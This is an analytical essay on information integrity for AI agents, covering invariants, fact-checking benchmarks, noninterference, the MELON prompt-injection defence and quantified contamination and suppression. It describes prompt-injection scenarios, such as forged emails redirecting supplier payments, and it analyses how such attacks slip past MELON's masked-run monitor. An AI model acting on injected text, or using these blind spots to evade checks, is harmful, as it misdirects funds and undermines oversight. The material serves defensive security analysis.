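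Software can enforce these conditions while a program runs. Birgisson and colleagues describe a monitor that stores the value of each e₁ at the start, evaluates e₂ at the end and stops the program from finishing if P fails. This works only if P is decidable, meaning that a computer can always work out whether it holds. By the end of an agent's run the money has already gone, so the monitor can instead run its check before every output. In their example, every credit card number sent to a server must have 16 digits. A payment tool could likewise reject any payment that would reduce the balance by anything other than £100.

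### What a program can check in prose

Li and colleagues state the condition for such checks more generally. They define the quality of a piece of data as a predicate that a program can compute, so the program can check whether any given value is good. A simple wrapper can then allow a change if the data would still be good afterwards, and otherwise substitute a known good value or raise an error. In their example, x must lie between 1 and 10, so when a program produces 11, the wrapper might return 1. For payments, only the error makes sense, because a substituted value could pay the supplier the wrong amount.

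They also give the example of a file system, which should never contain a date like June 32nd. A program can run similar checks on ordinary writing. It can confirm that a date exists, that the lines of an invoice add up, that an account number has the right number of digits and that a quoted sentence appears in the document cited for it. These tests check only the form of a text or its relation to another text. A calendar check would reject "Ten boxes arrived on 31 June" but accept "Ten boxes arrived on 30 June," even if only eight came.

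A predicate that tests that sentence must take evidence as input as well as the claim. A program, perhaps a language model, can then try to judge whether the evidence supports the claim. But the evidence is usually more text, such as a delivery note, which may also be inaccurate. Checking it against further text raises the same problem, so at some point somebody must have looked at the boxes.

An instruction such as "Delete the file" doesn't describe anything, so it is neither true nor false, and its accuracy is undefined rather than low. We can still ask whether the person giving it had the authority to do so, or whether obeying it would do harm. A report of an instruction, such as "The bookkeeper asked the assistant to delete the file", is true or false because it describes an event. An instruction can also contain an assertion. "Pay the £100 you owe us" implies that a debt exists, and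 a check can reject that claim.

This matters for prompt injection because an attacker can often choose between making a claim and giving an instruction. If he writes, "Our bank details have changed," a fact-checker with access to the supplier's real details could catch the lie. He could instead write, "Send the payment to the account ending in 4471," which, like the hidden line in the candidate's CV, is an instruction and contains no claim for even a perfect fact-checker to reject.

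### How well automated fact-checking works

An automated fact-checker usually retrieves evidence about a claim and then gives a verdict, such as supported, refuted or not enough information. Researchers score these verdicts against those of human annotators, so the results measure agreement with the annotators.

*Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (Pavlíček, Kotyrba et al., 2026) removed the retrieval stage to test how well models judge evidence they already have. It used 300 claims from AVeriTeC, a dataset of real claims that fact-checking organisations had examined. Each model received the annotators' evidence about a claim, mixed with passages about other claims. A model with 9 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets) reached the right verdict on 186 claims, or 62%. A model from the same family with 27 billion parameters was right on 156. The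 larger models in the study declined to decide far more often, and were no more accurate when they did decide. Asking the small model five times, with the passages in a different order each time, and taking the majority verdict raised its score to 196.

They also tried a stricter procedure, called a Tribunal. Two instances of a model quote passages for or against the claim, and ordinary code checks that each quotation appears in the evidence. Another model, the auditor, then judges what each quotation establishes, and code works out the verdict. The Tribunal abstained on almost half of the claims. When it did decide, it was right 77% to 81% of the time. Code had confirmed every quotation, but a genuine quotation may not prove what it is used to prove.

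Using an auditor from a different model family did not make the Tribunal's errors more independent of the single model's. If the roles are assigned to different language models that read the same passages, it may therefore be hard to achieve the workshop's strong separation of duties, in which people reach a result by independent routes.

Pavlíček and colleagues then withheld the annotators' evidence and left only the unrelated passages. The systems still gave a verdict on 7% to 14% of the claims. Some of those verdicts may have been correct, because a model can retain a claim from its training data, but nothing in those passages justified them.

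Automated fact-checking systems can perform much worse when they have to find their own evidence in an unfamiliar field. *How Robust Are Automated Fact-Checking Systems?* (Usmanova, Iklassov and colleagues, 2026) compared nine models on four datasets using macro-F1. This measure combines how often each type of verdict is right with how many cases of that type the system finds, then averages across types; a perfect score is 1. The best system on SciFact, a set of expert-written biomedical claims, scored 0.70 there but about 0.31 on ClimateCheck, where the claims come from social media and the evidence from 394,000 scientific abstracts. Replacing retrieved evidence with the annotators' own raised accuracy by 14 to 22 percentage points. The only general-purpose language models tested were two Llama 3.1 models from 2024, so newer ones may do better.

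The most accurate model on ClimateCheck, at 62%, predicted each verdict from the wording of the claim alone, without using any evidence. Usmanova and colleagues take this as a sign that the dataset contains patterns linking wording to verdicts. A high score on such a dataset is poor evidence that a system can distinguish true claims from false ones.

Language models have scored both very low and very high at checking political claims. *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking* (DeVerna, Yan and colleagues, 2025) tested 15 models on more than 6,000 claims that the fact-checking site PolitiFact had rated on a six-point scale from "True" to "Pants on Fire". Without outside sources, standard models had macro-F1 scores of roughly 0.1 to 0.3, and models built for longer reasoning did little better. Web search improved scores only moderately, even though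 PolitiFact's own articles were online.

The researchers then gave the models summaries of PolitiFact's articles, and the best score rose to 0.90. But each summary stated PolitiFact's verdict, so a model could do well by finding the right summary and copying the answer. This is useful when a person has already checked the claim, but the score is weak evidence of how the model would handle a new one. The models date from early 2025 or before.

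The other half of the problem is whether models write accurate text themselves. In *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025), Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues at Google scored 15 models on separate tests of accuracy. One asks whether a long answer stays within a document the model has received, which is a form of agreement with a specification. Another asks factual questions that the model must answer from memory, with Wikipedia as the reference, and a third allows web search. These are the percentages for four of the models:

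| Model | Supplied document | Memory | Web search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 69.0 | 76.4 | 83.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 74.2 | 63.2 | 63.9 |
| GPT-5 | 69.6 | 55.8 | 77.7 |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 62.1 | 30.6 | 73.2 |

Gemini 3 Pro had the best overall average, 68.8%, which also includes questions about images, but it was worse than its predecessor at staying within a supplied document. A model that knows more facts is not necessarily better at reporting what an invoice says. Cheng and colleagues selected memory questions that a set of open-source models struggled with, so the scores probably understate accuracy on everyday questions. All the models date from 2025, and stronger ones have appeared since.

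The scores themselves contain errors, because other language models assign them. Cheng and colleagues compared the automated judge with human raters on the image questions. The judge achieved a macro-F1 of 72.3 out of 100 at deciding whether an answer covered the essential facts, and 78.2 at spotting contradictions. A gap of a few points between two models on that test could therefore come from the judge's mistakes as much as from the models' own.

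Public benchmarks also favour published facts. The number of boxes that reached the company's storeroom is not on Wikipedia or PolitiFact. The only evidence may be the warehouse's receipt, and if the warehouse miscounted, a fact-checker that reads the receipt correctly will still confirm the wrong number.

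## Invariance: whether an attacker's text can change the outcome

A company could know who wrote every email in its mailbox, and check every claim in them, without knowing whether a stranger's email can make its email assistant redirect payments. To find out, it has to ask what the assistant would have done if the stranger had written something else. Noninterference is the formal requirement that the assistant would have done the same thing.

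### Noninterference

*Security Policies and Security Models* (Goguen and Meseguer, 1982) defines noninterference for two groups of users. The first group does not interfere with the second if nothing the first group does affects what the second group sees.

They model a system as a machine that starts in a fixed state and may change state with each command. Write out(w, u) for what user u sees after the machine has carried out the sequence of commands w, and P(w) for the same sequence with the first group's commands deleted. The first group does not interfere with the second if

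out(w, u) = out(P(w), u) for every sequence w and every user u in the second group.

In the invoice example, the first group is the strangers, and their commands are the emails they send. The second group is the bank, which sees the assistant's payment orders. If noninterference holds, deleting the strangers' emails from any day's traffic does not change the orders the bank receives.

Researchers have mostly used noninterference to define secrecy, but one of Goguen and Meseguer's examples concerns integrity. If the commands that create, write, modify or delete a file do not interfere with a certain user, nobody can use those commands to change what that user reads from the file. If the file did not exist at the start, the system will always report to that user that the file does not exist, whatever anyone else has done.

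Later definitions usually compare two runs in which the untrusted input differs. Birgisson and colleagues mark every variable in a program's memory as trusted or untrusted. Write m₁ ≈ m₂ if two memories agree on all the trusted variables. A program satisfies noninterference if, whenever it finishes in memory m₁′ from m₁ and in m₂′ from m₂,

m₁ ≈ m₂ implies m₁′ ≈ m₂′.

Invariance means that the same trusted inputs give the same trusted outputs. For example, an aircraft's entertainment system must not affect the autopilot, although the autopilot may send the arrival time to the passengers' screens.

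In Goguen and Meseguer's model, deleting the strangers' emails and changing them lead to the same property. If two sequences w₁ and w₂ differ only in the strangers' commands, then P(w₁) and P(w₂) are the same sequence, so

out(w₁, u) = out(P(w₁), u) = out(P(w₂), u) = out(w₂, u).

The definition doesn't cover influence that passes through a trusted person. If a fraudster phones Ana, the supplier's clerk, and talks her into putting his account number on the invoice, the trusted input has changed, so the two runs are no longer comparable. Noninterference also doesn't limit what a program does with trusted data. A program that doubles every figure in the ledger passes because it doubles them in both runs, so a data invariant is needed to catch the error.

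The comparison also depends on when the attacker can write. In *Security Properties through the Lens of Modal Logic*, Soloviev, Balliu and Guanciale (2023) give a program that sets an untrusted variable to 0 and then copies it into a trusted one. An attacker who can write only before the program starts has no influence on the result, but one who can write between the two steps controls it. If the assistant searches the mailbox once to find the invoice and again just before paying, a fair test has to vary the stranger's emails at both points.

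### Runs that never finish

Birgisson and colleagues compare only runs that finish, which makes their definition "termination-insensitive". Suppose a program pays £100 unless a stranger's email contains the word "hold", in which case it loops forever. Every run that finishes pays £100, so the program satisfies the definition, even though a stranger can stop the payment.

The problem is worse if the program never finishes. An assistant that sends money to whatever account a stranger names and then goes on waiting for new mail also passes, because it has no finished runs to compare. Soloviev and colleagues use small programs with the same structure to show which leaks of secrets a termination-insensitive definition allows.

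Birgisson and colleagues ignore this channel because very little information can pass through it in their setting. This reason suits secrets better than payments, since one bit of influence is enough to stop a payment. In *Attacker Control and Impact for Confidentiality and Integrity*, Askarov and Myers (2011) object that earlier definitions of a related property cannot describe programs such as servers, which are meant to keep running, so they look at each event as the program produces it instead of waiting for the end. An assistant that watches a mailbox all day resembles a server, so the company should compare the payments made up to each moment. Under that comparison, the assistant that pays strangers fails, while the program that stops at "hold" fails only if the definition also counts getting stuck as a difference.

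### Two programs that both pay £100

Suppose an attacker has taken over the supplier's mailbox, so the latest email is untrusted input. One payment program always pays the supplier £100. Another pays whatever amount the email states, which today is £100.

| The email states | The first program pays | The second program pays |
|---|---|---|
| £100 | £100 | £100 |
| £900 | £100 | £900 |

Only the first program is invariant, but today's runs are identical. An auditor with today's email and bank statement could not tell which program the company uses, because the difference lies in what would have happened with a different email.

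A better test of single runs would not help, because it would have to accept every run of every invariant program. It would accept a payment of £100 after an email that states £100, because the first program does that, and a payment of £900 after an email that states £900, because a program that always pays £900 is also invariant. The same argument covers any other amount, so the test would accept every run of the second program too. Data invariants therefore cannot express noninterference, because they check one run at a time.

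It also makes no sense to ask whether an email is invariant. An email full of orders to send money abroad has no effect on the first program, while an ordinary-looking invoice can make the second overpay. A scanner that looks for suspicious wording may be useful, but it checks only the email, so its result would be the same for both programs.

A single pair of runs can prove that a program is *not* invariant, as the table shows for the second program, but matching pairs never prove that a program is invariant. A third program might pay £100 unless the email contains one particular string of 20 letters, and a tester who tried a million emails would almost certainly miss it. Proving invariance requires reasoning about the program itself, which is easy for the first program because it has no step that reads the email. The same argument doesn't work for a language model that reads the email and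 the bookkeeper's request in one stream.

### Why labels only approximate invariance

Label tracking is a way of doing that reasoning automatically. The monitor that Birgisson and colleagues use to enforce data invariants also checks each assignment. It allows a value into a variable only if the value's integrity label is at least as high as the variable's. Consider this program, where h is trusted and l is untrusted:

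h := l
h := 0

The monitor blocks the first line because that line would put untrusted data in h. But h would have ended at 0 in every run, so the monitor rejects a program that satisfies noninterference. The assistant would run into the same problem if it copied a figure from a stranger's email into a draft payment and then replaced it with the figure from the ledger.

The monitor rejects some harmless programs, but Birgisson and colleagues prove that any program running under it satisfies their definition. A better monitor could accept more of the harmless programs, but none could get every case right. A perfect checker would have to handle a program that performs some calculation with no inputs and then sets h := l. If the calculation finishes, the attacker controls h. If it never finishes, there are no completed runs to compare, so the program passes. The checker's result would therefore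 show whether the calculation finishes, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can determine this for all calculations.

Simpler tools can instead miss an attacker's influence. According to Birgisson and colleagues, the taint tracking in Perl, PHP and Ruby follows only direct copying. It would therefore miss the influence in Li and colleagues' program, where an untrusted variable determines a trusted one without being copied. The monitor catches this because it also keeps the labels of the conditions that led the program to its current step.

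Checks of a whole computer use the same approximation. Shankar, Jaeger and Sailer, in *Toward Automated Information-Flow Integrity Verification for Security-Critical Applications*, searched a Linux system's permissions for routes from untrusted programs to trusted ones. In their example, an untrusted user alters the configuration file of a remote-login server through a scheduled script. They found and fixed several real errors of this general kind. They accept that not every route they flag is exploitable, but closing all of them also closes the exploitable ones.

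A server must still read what strangers send it, so the tool lets developers mark certain inputs as filtered. It checks that the mark is present, but not that the filter works.

Labels are an even rougher guide with a language model. Once the model reads a stranger's page, every later tool call gets a lower label, as under Biba's low-water mark policy. Comparing runs can show which of those calls the page changed, provided the company has decided which differences matter.

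### Which outputs should stay the same

*Readable Before Actionable* (2026) gives the example of a user who only wants a summary of an email that contains a request to delete a database. The email's text has to affect the summary, but it should not affect whether the database is deleted.

Suppose the bookkeeper asks the assistant to summarise a web page and email her the result. If *every* output had to be invariant, she would get the same summary whatever the page said, and the assistant would have no reason to open the page. The company therefore has to choose which outputs to protect.

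According to *The Claws in Plain Sight* (2026), injected text can affect which tool a model selects, the arguments (input values, such as the recipient of an email) it supplies, and how it interprets the results of earlier calls. The table shows what the company would gain and lose by holding different outputs fixed.

| What must stay the same | What the page can no longer do | What the assistant can no longer do |
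|---|---|---|
| The tools it calls | add a payment | open a spreadsheet only if the page links to one |
| Their arguments | change who receives the summary | put the summary in the email |
| The order of the calls | make it overwrite last week's summary before archiving it | read a linked page first when the text depends on it |
| The final wording | mislead the bookkeeper | summarise the page |

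Fixing all the arguments is too strict even for this simple task. The recipient and the body of the email are arguments of the same tool call, but only the recipient should be independent of the page, so the company has to protect individual fields. It also has to decide when two values count as equal, because "£100" and "100.00 GBP" are the same amount.

Several systems protect only an agent's effects and let the rest vary. *AgentSentry* (2026) models the agent's internal context separately from the outside world, such as an inbox or a file system, so a page can be allowed to change the context but not the outside world. *CausalArmor* (2026) separates privileged tools, such as those that write or send, from non-privileged ones, such as those that search or read. It focuses on unauthorised privileged actions but lets users change which tools are privileged. They may need to, because opening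 a web address can also have an effect. If the address contains the company's bank balance, whoever runs the website learns it.

*Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component* (2026) covers every executed call with side effects, including its arguments, but it compares each call with what the user's request authorises instead of with a second run. This test requires someone to decide what the request authorised.

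Some tasks require an untrusted text to influence an effect. If the company treats the supplier's email as untrusted but wants to pay the total it states, the payment cannot be fully invariant. Birgisson and colleagues handle such cases with delimited endorsement. The programmer names the expressions that may have an influence, here the invoice total. The definition then compares only those runs that agree on the trusted inputs *and* on the total:

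if m₁ ≈ m₂ and m₁(total) = m₂(total), then m₁′ ≈ m₂′.

Two emails with the same total must lead to the same payment, so an extra sentence about new bank details must not change the payee. The total itself may change the payment, so an attacker who controls the email still controls the amount. Askarov and Myers note that many programs people consider secure need exceptions like this, because plain noninterference is too rigid.

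### When the model answers at random

This section has so far assumed that the same input always produces the same output. But a language model usually assigns a probability to each possible next token and picks one at random according to those probabilities, so an agent may act differently on two runs with identical prompts. *AttriGuard* (2026) therefore treats an agent's next action as a sample from a distribution.

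Noninterference then has to compare probabilities. Write P(o | t, u) for the probability of protected output o when the trusted input is t and the untrusted input is u. The system is invariant if

P(o | t, u₁) = P(o | t, u₂) for every o, every t, and any two untrusted inputs u₁ and u₂.

If every probability is 0 or 1, this is the earlier definition again.

Suppose the assistant calls the payment tool in 1% of runs when it summarises an ordinary page, and in 40% of runs when the page contains an attacker's text. The attacker's text raises the probability of a payment call by 39 percentage points, so the assistant is not invariant.

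Comparing one run of each kind would be a poor way to discover this, because neither a match nor a mismatch in one pair is good evidence about the text's effect. The two runs differ with probability 0.01 × 0.60 + 0.99 × 0.40, or about 40%, so most such comparisons show no difference. Two runs that both include the attacker's text differ even more often, with probability 2 × 0.40 × 0.60 = 48%.

Twenty runs of each kind are much more informative, because the chance of seeing no payment is 82% with the ordinary page and about 1 in 27,000 with the attacker's page.

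Comparing only which outcomes are possible would also be a mistake. Purdue University's *Noninterference and Nondeducibility*, a set of lecture slides, gives an example about secrets. One user sends a message, and the system scrambles it with another user's string of bits, where a 0 leaves a bit of the message unchanged and a 1 flips it. If 99% of the string is zeros, an outsider can read nearly all of the message. But no message is impossible, so the system still satisfies a definition of security based only on possibility. The payment tool would satisfy it too, since the assistant might or might not call the tool with either page.

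Sampling can reveal a large difference in probability but cannot prove that two probabilities are exactly equal. A tester would need roughly 160,000 runs of each kind to reliably distinguish 1% from 1.1%. The company therefore has to tolerate some small difference, and it should account for repeated attacks when deciding how much. If each malicious email has an independent 1% chance of causing a payment, a hundred such emails have a 63% chance of causing at least one.

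The comparison must also cover the payee and the amount. An attacker who leaves the payment rate at 1% but changes where the money goes has still broken invariance.

### Running an agent twice

Some defences compare runs while an agent is working. *MELON* (Zhu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) builds on the observation that when an attack succeeds, the agent's next action depends less on the user's request. It therefore reruns the agent without the user's task and checks whether the agent still takes the same action.

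Before the agent carries out a tool call, MELON runs the model a second time. This masked run keeps the emails and web pages the agent has retrieved, but replaces the user's task with a neutral prompt such as "Summarize the provided content. If there are any instructions, execute them." If a tool call in the original run closely resembles one the masked run has produced so far, MELON attributes the call to the retrieved text and stops the agent.

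MELON measures how similar calls are by turning their descriptions into vectors and comparing them. For some tools it ignores certain arguments. It compares an email's recipient but not its contents, for example, so it too protects only part of a call.

Zhu and colleagues tested MELON on AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 user tasks for banking, travel, office and messaging agents. Pairing those tasks with attackers' goals gives 629 attack cases. They used three models and four ways of wording the attack. They counted an attack as successful only if the agent completed every step of the attacker's task. The table shows results without and with MELON, averaged over the four wordings except in the last column, where there was no attack.

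| Model | Attacks that succeed | User's task completed under attack | User's task completed with no attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 16.1% → 0.2% | 69.1% → 58.8% | 80.4% → 68.0% |
| o3-mini | 15.8% → 1.0% | 46.5% → 36.3% | 57.7% → 50.5% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 28.5% → 1.3% | 54.7% → 46.3% | 74.9% → 63.9% |

MELON reduced successful attacks on GPT-4o from 321 of the 629 cases to 6 when the attacker used the most effective wording. MELON's second run roughly doubles the cost of calling the model. Agents also completed fewer tasks with MELON, even when nobody was attacking them.

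When Zhu and colleagues compared the model's whole response instead of only its tool calls, the success rate of that strongest attack rose from 0.95% to 17.33%. Two runs can make the same money transfer but word their replies differently, so comparing the wording can miss the match.

On GPT-4o, MELON stopped 9 of the 97 tasks when there was no attack. In all nine, the user had asked the agent to follow instructions from an outside source, such as a to-do list on a website. Zhu and colleagues argue that these are real security risks, not false alarms. They have a point about the risk, but the user did want the list to control the agent's actions. A company that wants to allow this has to exclude those tool calls from the outputs it protects.

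They also examined 66 attacks that MELON missed across the three models. In 48 of them, the attack succeeded through the agent's written reply, for example by persuading the user to make an expensive purchase. MELON compares only tool calls, so it could not catch these. In another 10, the original run used information it already had while the masked run called a tool to get it, so the calls didn't match. The other 8 involved invented information or calls to tools that did not exist.

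All three models ran at temperature 0, where a model always picks the most probable token. This makes runs easier to compare but can hide an attacker's influence. If one token decides whether the assistant pays, and an attacker raises the probability of paying from 1% to 40%, the assistant still never pays at temperature 0. At an ordinary setting, it would pay in 40% of runs. The models also date from 2024 and early 2025, and the four attack wordings were not designed to defeat MELON.

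The method has a deeper limit. MELON removes the trusted request and keeps the attacker's text, whereas a test of noninterference would keep the request and change the attacker's text. The difference matters when an action depends on both. Suppose the bookkeeper asks the assistant to pay the supplier, and a forged email contains the sentence "Our account number now ends in 4471." In the original run, the assistant pays the attacker. In the masked run, there is no request to pay anyone and the email contains no instruction, so the assistant probably makes no payment. The calls then do not match, so MELON allows the payment to the attacker.

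Zhu and colleagues call their defence provable because they also describe a version that uses many different neutral prompts, and its error rate falls exponentially as prompts are added. If harmless actions have an average similarity of 0.3, attacks average 0.7 and the threshold is 0.5, their formula for 100 prompts gives an error of at most e⁻⁸, or about 0.0003. But the formula assumes that the masked runs err independently, although they all give the same text to the same model. It also assumes that attacks score above the threshold on average. The forged account number would probably score below it, in which case adding prompts would make MELON miss the attack more consistently.

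Replacing the suspect email and running the assistant again would expose the forgery, because the payee would change, but it would also flag a genuine change of bank details for the same reason. The full title of *Influence Is Not Authority* (2026) describes this problem, in which causal signals make legitimate tool use look like an attack. A second run can show that the email determined the payee, but the company still has to find out whether the supplier really changed its bank details.

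## Why integrity is not simply confidentiality reversed

Noninterference can protect a company's secrets as well as its payments, with almost no change to the definition. Li and colleagues use one formula for both. Suppose a program f takes inputs a and b and produces outputs c and d. For confidentiality, a and c are secret, while b and d are public. The program keeps its secrets if

f(a, b) = (c, d) implies f(a′, b) = (c′, d) for all a and a′.

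Replacing a with a′ may change the secret output, but the public output must still be d, so someone who sees only public data learns nothing about a. The integrity version replaces "secret" with "untrusted" and "public" with "trusted". If a is a stranger's email, b is the bookkeeper's request and d is the payment, the formula requires that the email not affect the payment.

Computer scientists call the two properties duals. Sabelfeld and Myers (2003), in *Language-Based Information-Flow Security*, credit Biba with first observing this. Confidentiality keeps information from flowing to inappropriate destinations, and integrity keeps it from flowing from inappropriate sources. Other parts of the two theories also match:

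| Confidentiality | Integrity |
|---|---|
| secret data | untrusted data |
| public data | trusted data |
| who can read the data | who could have written the data |
| where the data may go next | where the data came from |
| declassification, the deliberate release of a secret | endorsement |

The permitted direction of data flow also reverses. Data may move to a place that fewer people can read when the goal is confidentiality, and to a place that more people can write to when the goal is integrity.

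Li and colleagues use the formula a third time, for availability, with "undependable" and "dependable" data. This suggests that the formula is about dependence in general, and that secrecy and trust are two reasons to care about it.

### What carries over

The main practical benefit is that a tool built to protect secrets can also protect trusted data. Sandhu points out that putting high integrity at the top of the ranking is only a convention. With low integrity at the top instead, Biba's rules become those of the Bell–LaPadula model, the military secrecy rules that Biba had reversed. A system that enforces one set of rules can therefore enforce the other once someone renames the labels.

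The same system can enforce confidentiality and integrity at once by giving each piece of data a label for each. A company's payroll file might be secret and trusted, while a stranger's email is public and untrusted. The integrity rule stops the email from influencing the payroll file, and the confidentiality rule stops the payroll file from reaching the stranger, so no information may flow between the file and the email.

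Proofs also carry over from confidentiality to integrity. Birgisson and colleagues adapted their monitor from one that Askarov and Sabelfeld designed to control the release of secrets. The original monitor checks that an expression still has its starting value when the program declassifies it, and the adapted monitor makes the same check when the program endorses an expression. To prove that their monitor enforces noninterference, Birgisson and colleagues refer readers to the earlier proof about secrets.

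*SIF* (Chong, Vikram and Myers) applies information-flow control to web applications. Developers can annotate a program with confidentiality and integrity policies, and users can add requirements while it runs. Another tool, Flow Caml, does not distinguish confidentiality from integrity and lets programmers choose what its security levels mean.

Even within information flow, some formal systems can express one property more easily than the other. Soloviev and colleagues translate both into modal logic, which can describe what someone knows, can do or may do. Their confidentiality formula requires that an outsider could already have predicted anything she will come to know. Their integrity formula requires that an attacker has permission to cause anything he can cause by acting and then waiting. The formulas have different structures, but Soloviev and colleagues prove that each is equivalent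 to the standard definition of its property for the programs they consider.

The difference matters when a company wants to make an exception. In this logic, the company can let an outsider learn one chosen fact, such as whether two secret bits are equal. Soloviev and colleagues find no straightforward way to let an outsider influence just one chosen fact, so they permit influence over a whole variable. But the delimited endorsement of Birgisson and colleagues can already limit an email's influence to a single expression, such as the invoice total, so the difficulty may come from the choice of logic more than from integrity itself.

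### When the program computes the wrong thing

Garbling data affects confidentiality and integrity differently. Li and colleagues compare garbling a secret to shredding the paper it is written on, which only makes the secret harder to recover. Garbling a trusted record, however, ruins it. If the assistant scrambles a supplier's confidential price list, a thief who steals the result learns less, but if it scrambles the supplier's account number before making a payment, the supplier doesn't get the money.

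In the main example, a trusted program opens a file and gives its file handle, fh, a number that identifies the file, to downloaded code that is supposed to store the number and return it later. The downloaded code stores fh − fh instead.

The handle starts with the label "untainted", meaning that no untrusted data has influenced it. Subtracting one untainted number from another involves no untrusted data either, so the compiler lets the code store and return the result as untainted. If the trusted program handed over 7, it gets back 0, as it would for any other handle, and can no longer find its file.

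The code also satisfies noninterference, because it reads no untrusted data that could affect its output. If the handle had been a secret, returning 0 would have been safe, since 0 reveals nothing about the original number. A company can therefore let downloaded code process its secrets once the compiler has checked where the data can flow, but that check doesn't show that what the code returns is correct.

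Li and colleagues compare several ways things can go wrong. The table gives their verdicts for the decentralised label model, whose labels record who has authority over the data. For trusted data, they assume that a trusted person wrote the code.

| What goes wrong | Secret data | Trusted data |
|---|---|---|
| The code computes the wrong result | stays secret | loses integrity |
| The code moves data against the labels | compiler rejects the code | compiler rejects the code |
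| Someone with authority relabels data by mistake | leaks | loses integrity |
| Someone without authority tries to relabel data | compiler rejects the code | compiler rejects the code |

Only the first row differs, and the verdict for secrets in that row depends on the other checks. Suppose a company deliberately publishes its average salary, but a bug makes the program output one employee's salary instead. This wrong computation leaks a secret because the company has authorised the release of whatever the program computes. A wrong computation protects a secret only if it loses information or its result stays private.

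An obvious reply to the file-handle example is to count the downloaded code itself as untrusted input. Soloviev and colleagues note that an attacker who can insert code into a program is no more powerful than one who can write data, because the program could include an interpreter that runs instructions stored in the attacker's variables. If the code counts as input, noninterference compares runs with different downloaded code. One version returns 7 and another returns 0, so the trusted output depends on untrusted input and the program violates noninterference.

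This approach deals with malicious code, but everything the downloaded code returns now counts as untrusted, even when the code is benign and returns the right handle. The approach also does nothing about mistakes in code the company trusts.

Sabelfeld and Myers note that a computing system can damage integrity without any contact with the outside world, by computing data incorrectly. A computer in a sealed room cannot leak a secret, but it can still add up a ledger wrongly. Sabelfeld and Myers conclude that strong enforcement of integrity requires proving programs correct, which is often daunting.

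A language model can damage text in the same way. Suppose the assistant reads only the supplier's genuine email, which correctly asks for £100, and tells the bookkeeper that the supplier wants £1,000. No attacker wrote any of the assistant's input, and no stranger's email could have changed the result. A label listing the supplier and the assistant as writers would be accurate, but the figure would still be wrong. Strong models make such errors too, as the FACTS scores for staying within a supplied document show.

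### Contamination and suppression

Clarkson and Schneider's *Quantification of Integrity* measures these two kinds of damage separately. Contamination is the amount of untrusted information that reaches a trusted output, and suppression is the amount of trusted information that the output loses.

Both measures use entropy, which expresses uncertainty in bits. A value that is equally likely to be 0 or 1 has an entropy of 1 bit, and a value that someone can work out for certain has an entropy of 0. Write H(x | y) for the uncertainty that remains about x once someone knows y. For a trusted input t, an untrusted input u and a trusted output o,

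contamination = H(u | t) − H(u | t, o)

suppression = H(t | o).

The first formula measures how much the output reveals about u to someone who already knows t. This is a measure of influence because an output can reveal something about u only if u affected it. Replacing "untrusted" with "secret" and "trusted" with "public" turns the formula into an existing measure of how much a program leaks, so contamination has an exact dual in confidentiality.

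Clarkson and Schneider imagine a sender who supplies t and a receiver who sees only the output and tries to recover t from it. Suppression measures how much the receiver still doesn't know about t.

Suppose t and u are independent bits, each equally likely to be 0 or 1. Three small programs show that the measures can differ.

When the program outputs both bits, (t, u), someone who knows t has 1 bit of uncertainty about u before seeing the output and none afterwards, so contamination is 1 bit. Suppression is 0 because the output contains t. Clarkson and Schneider count the contamination even though a reader could ignore u, because they measure only what is in the output.

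If the output is **t XOR u**, it is 0 when the two bits are equal and 1 when they differ. Someone who knows t and the output can work out u, so contamination is again 1 bit. But a receiver who sees only the output cannot tell what t was. An output of 0, for example, is equally likely to come from two 0s or two 1s. Suppression is therefore also 1 bit.

**Output 0.** The output contains no information about u, so contamination is 1 − 1 = 0 bits. It also contains no information about t, so suppression is 1 bit. This is a simple version of the file-handle example, since t − t is always 0.

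| Output | Contamination | Suppression of t |
|---|---|---|
| (t, u) | 1 bit | 0 bits |
| t XOR u | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| 0 | 0 bits | 1 bit |

The second program has one bit of contamination and one bit of suppression, even though its output is only one bit long, because contamination measures what enters the output and suppression measures what is missing from it.

Clarkson and Schneider also separate the attacker's share of suppression from the program's. The attacker's share is the most suppression he can cause by choosing how to set u, minus the least. If the program outputs t XOR u, he can hide t completely by choosing u at random, or leave it intact by always choosing 0, so he controls 1 − 0 = 1 bit. If the program always outputs 0, suppression is 1 bit whatever he does, so he controls none of it.

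The same idea extends to programs that do more than pass on a message. Program suppression is the uncertainty about the correct output once the actual output is known. Suppose a delivery should contain ten boxes, each equally likely to be present (1) or missing (0), and a program adds up the ten values. If a bug makes it skip the first box, it suppresses exactly 1 bit, the information about that box. If it instead adds an eleventh value, which an attacker has set to 0 or 1 at random, it suppresses about 0.93 bits. The loss is slightly smaller because some totals reveal the correct output. For example, a total of 0 is possible only if every box is missing and the attacker chose 0.

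The first bug needs no attacker, so it causes no contamination. It is a small example of the damage Sabelfeld and Myers describe, and a definition based only on flow would not cover it.

### Why suppression has no useful dual

Replacing the integrity terms in the definition of program suppression with confidentiality terms gives the amount of information that a program's public output fails to reveal about the *correct* public output. This quantity doesn't measure secrecy. Suppose a web page should display today's date. If it displays the date and the company's bank password, it scores 0 because it reveals everything about the correct output, even though it leaks the password. A blank page leaks nothing but scores above 0.

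Clarkson and Schneider conclude that suppression does not seem to have a dual. *Quantification of integrity* (2014), the journal version, says more carefully that suppression has no "interesting" confidentiality duals.

Suppression is still related to confidentiality, but as a trade-off. Suppose a program takes data that is both secret and trusted, has no other input, and publishes some of it. Clarkson and Schneider prove that the information it leaks and the information it suppresses then add up to the information in the original data. In their example, a database publishes the birth dates of people known to have been born in 1865, with every date equally likely:

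| Published | Leaked | Suppressed |
|---|---|---|
| full date | 8.5 bits | 0 bits |
| month and year | 3.6 bits | 4.9 bits |
| year only | 0 bits | 8.5 bits |

This makes the comparison with shredded paper exact. A researcher using the data cannot recover any bit that the database withholds to protect someone's privacy.

But suppression does not fully measure accuracy. If an attacker always sets u to 1, the XOR program always outputs the opposite of t. A receiver who knows this can flip every answer back, so suppression is 0 even though every output is wrong. Clarkson and Schneider accept this because they measure whether a knowledgeable user could recover the right answer, but a bank that receives the wrong account number will not try to decode it.

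They also define a version of suppression based on what the receiver believes. If she is 99% sure that u is 0 when it is 1, the output leads her to give the true value of t a probability of 1%. Suppression is then −log₂ 0.01, or about 6.6 bits. That is more than the 1 bit of uncertainty she started with, so the output has left her worse informed.

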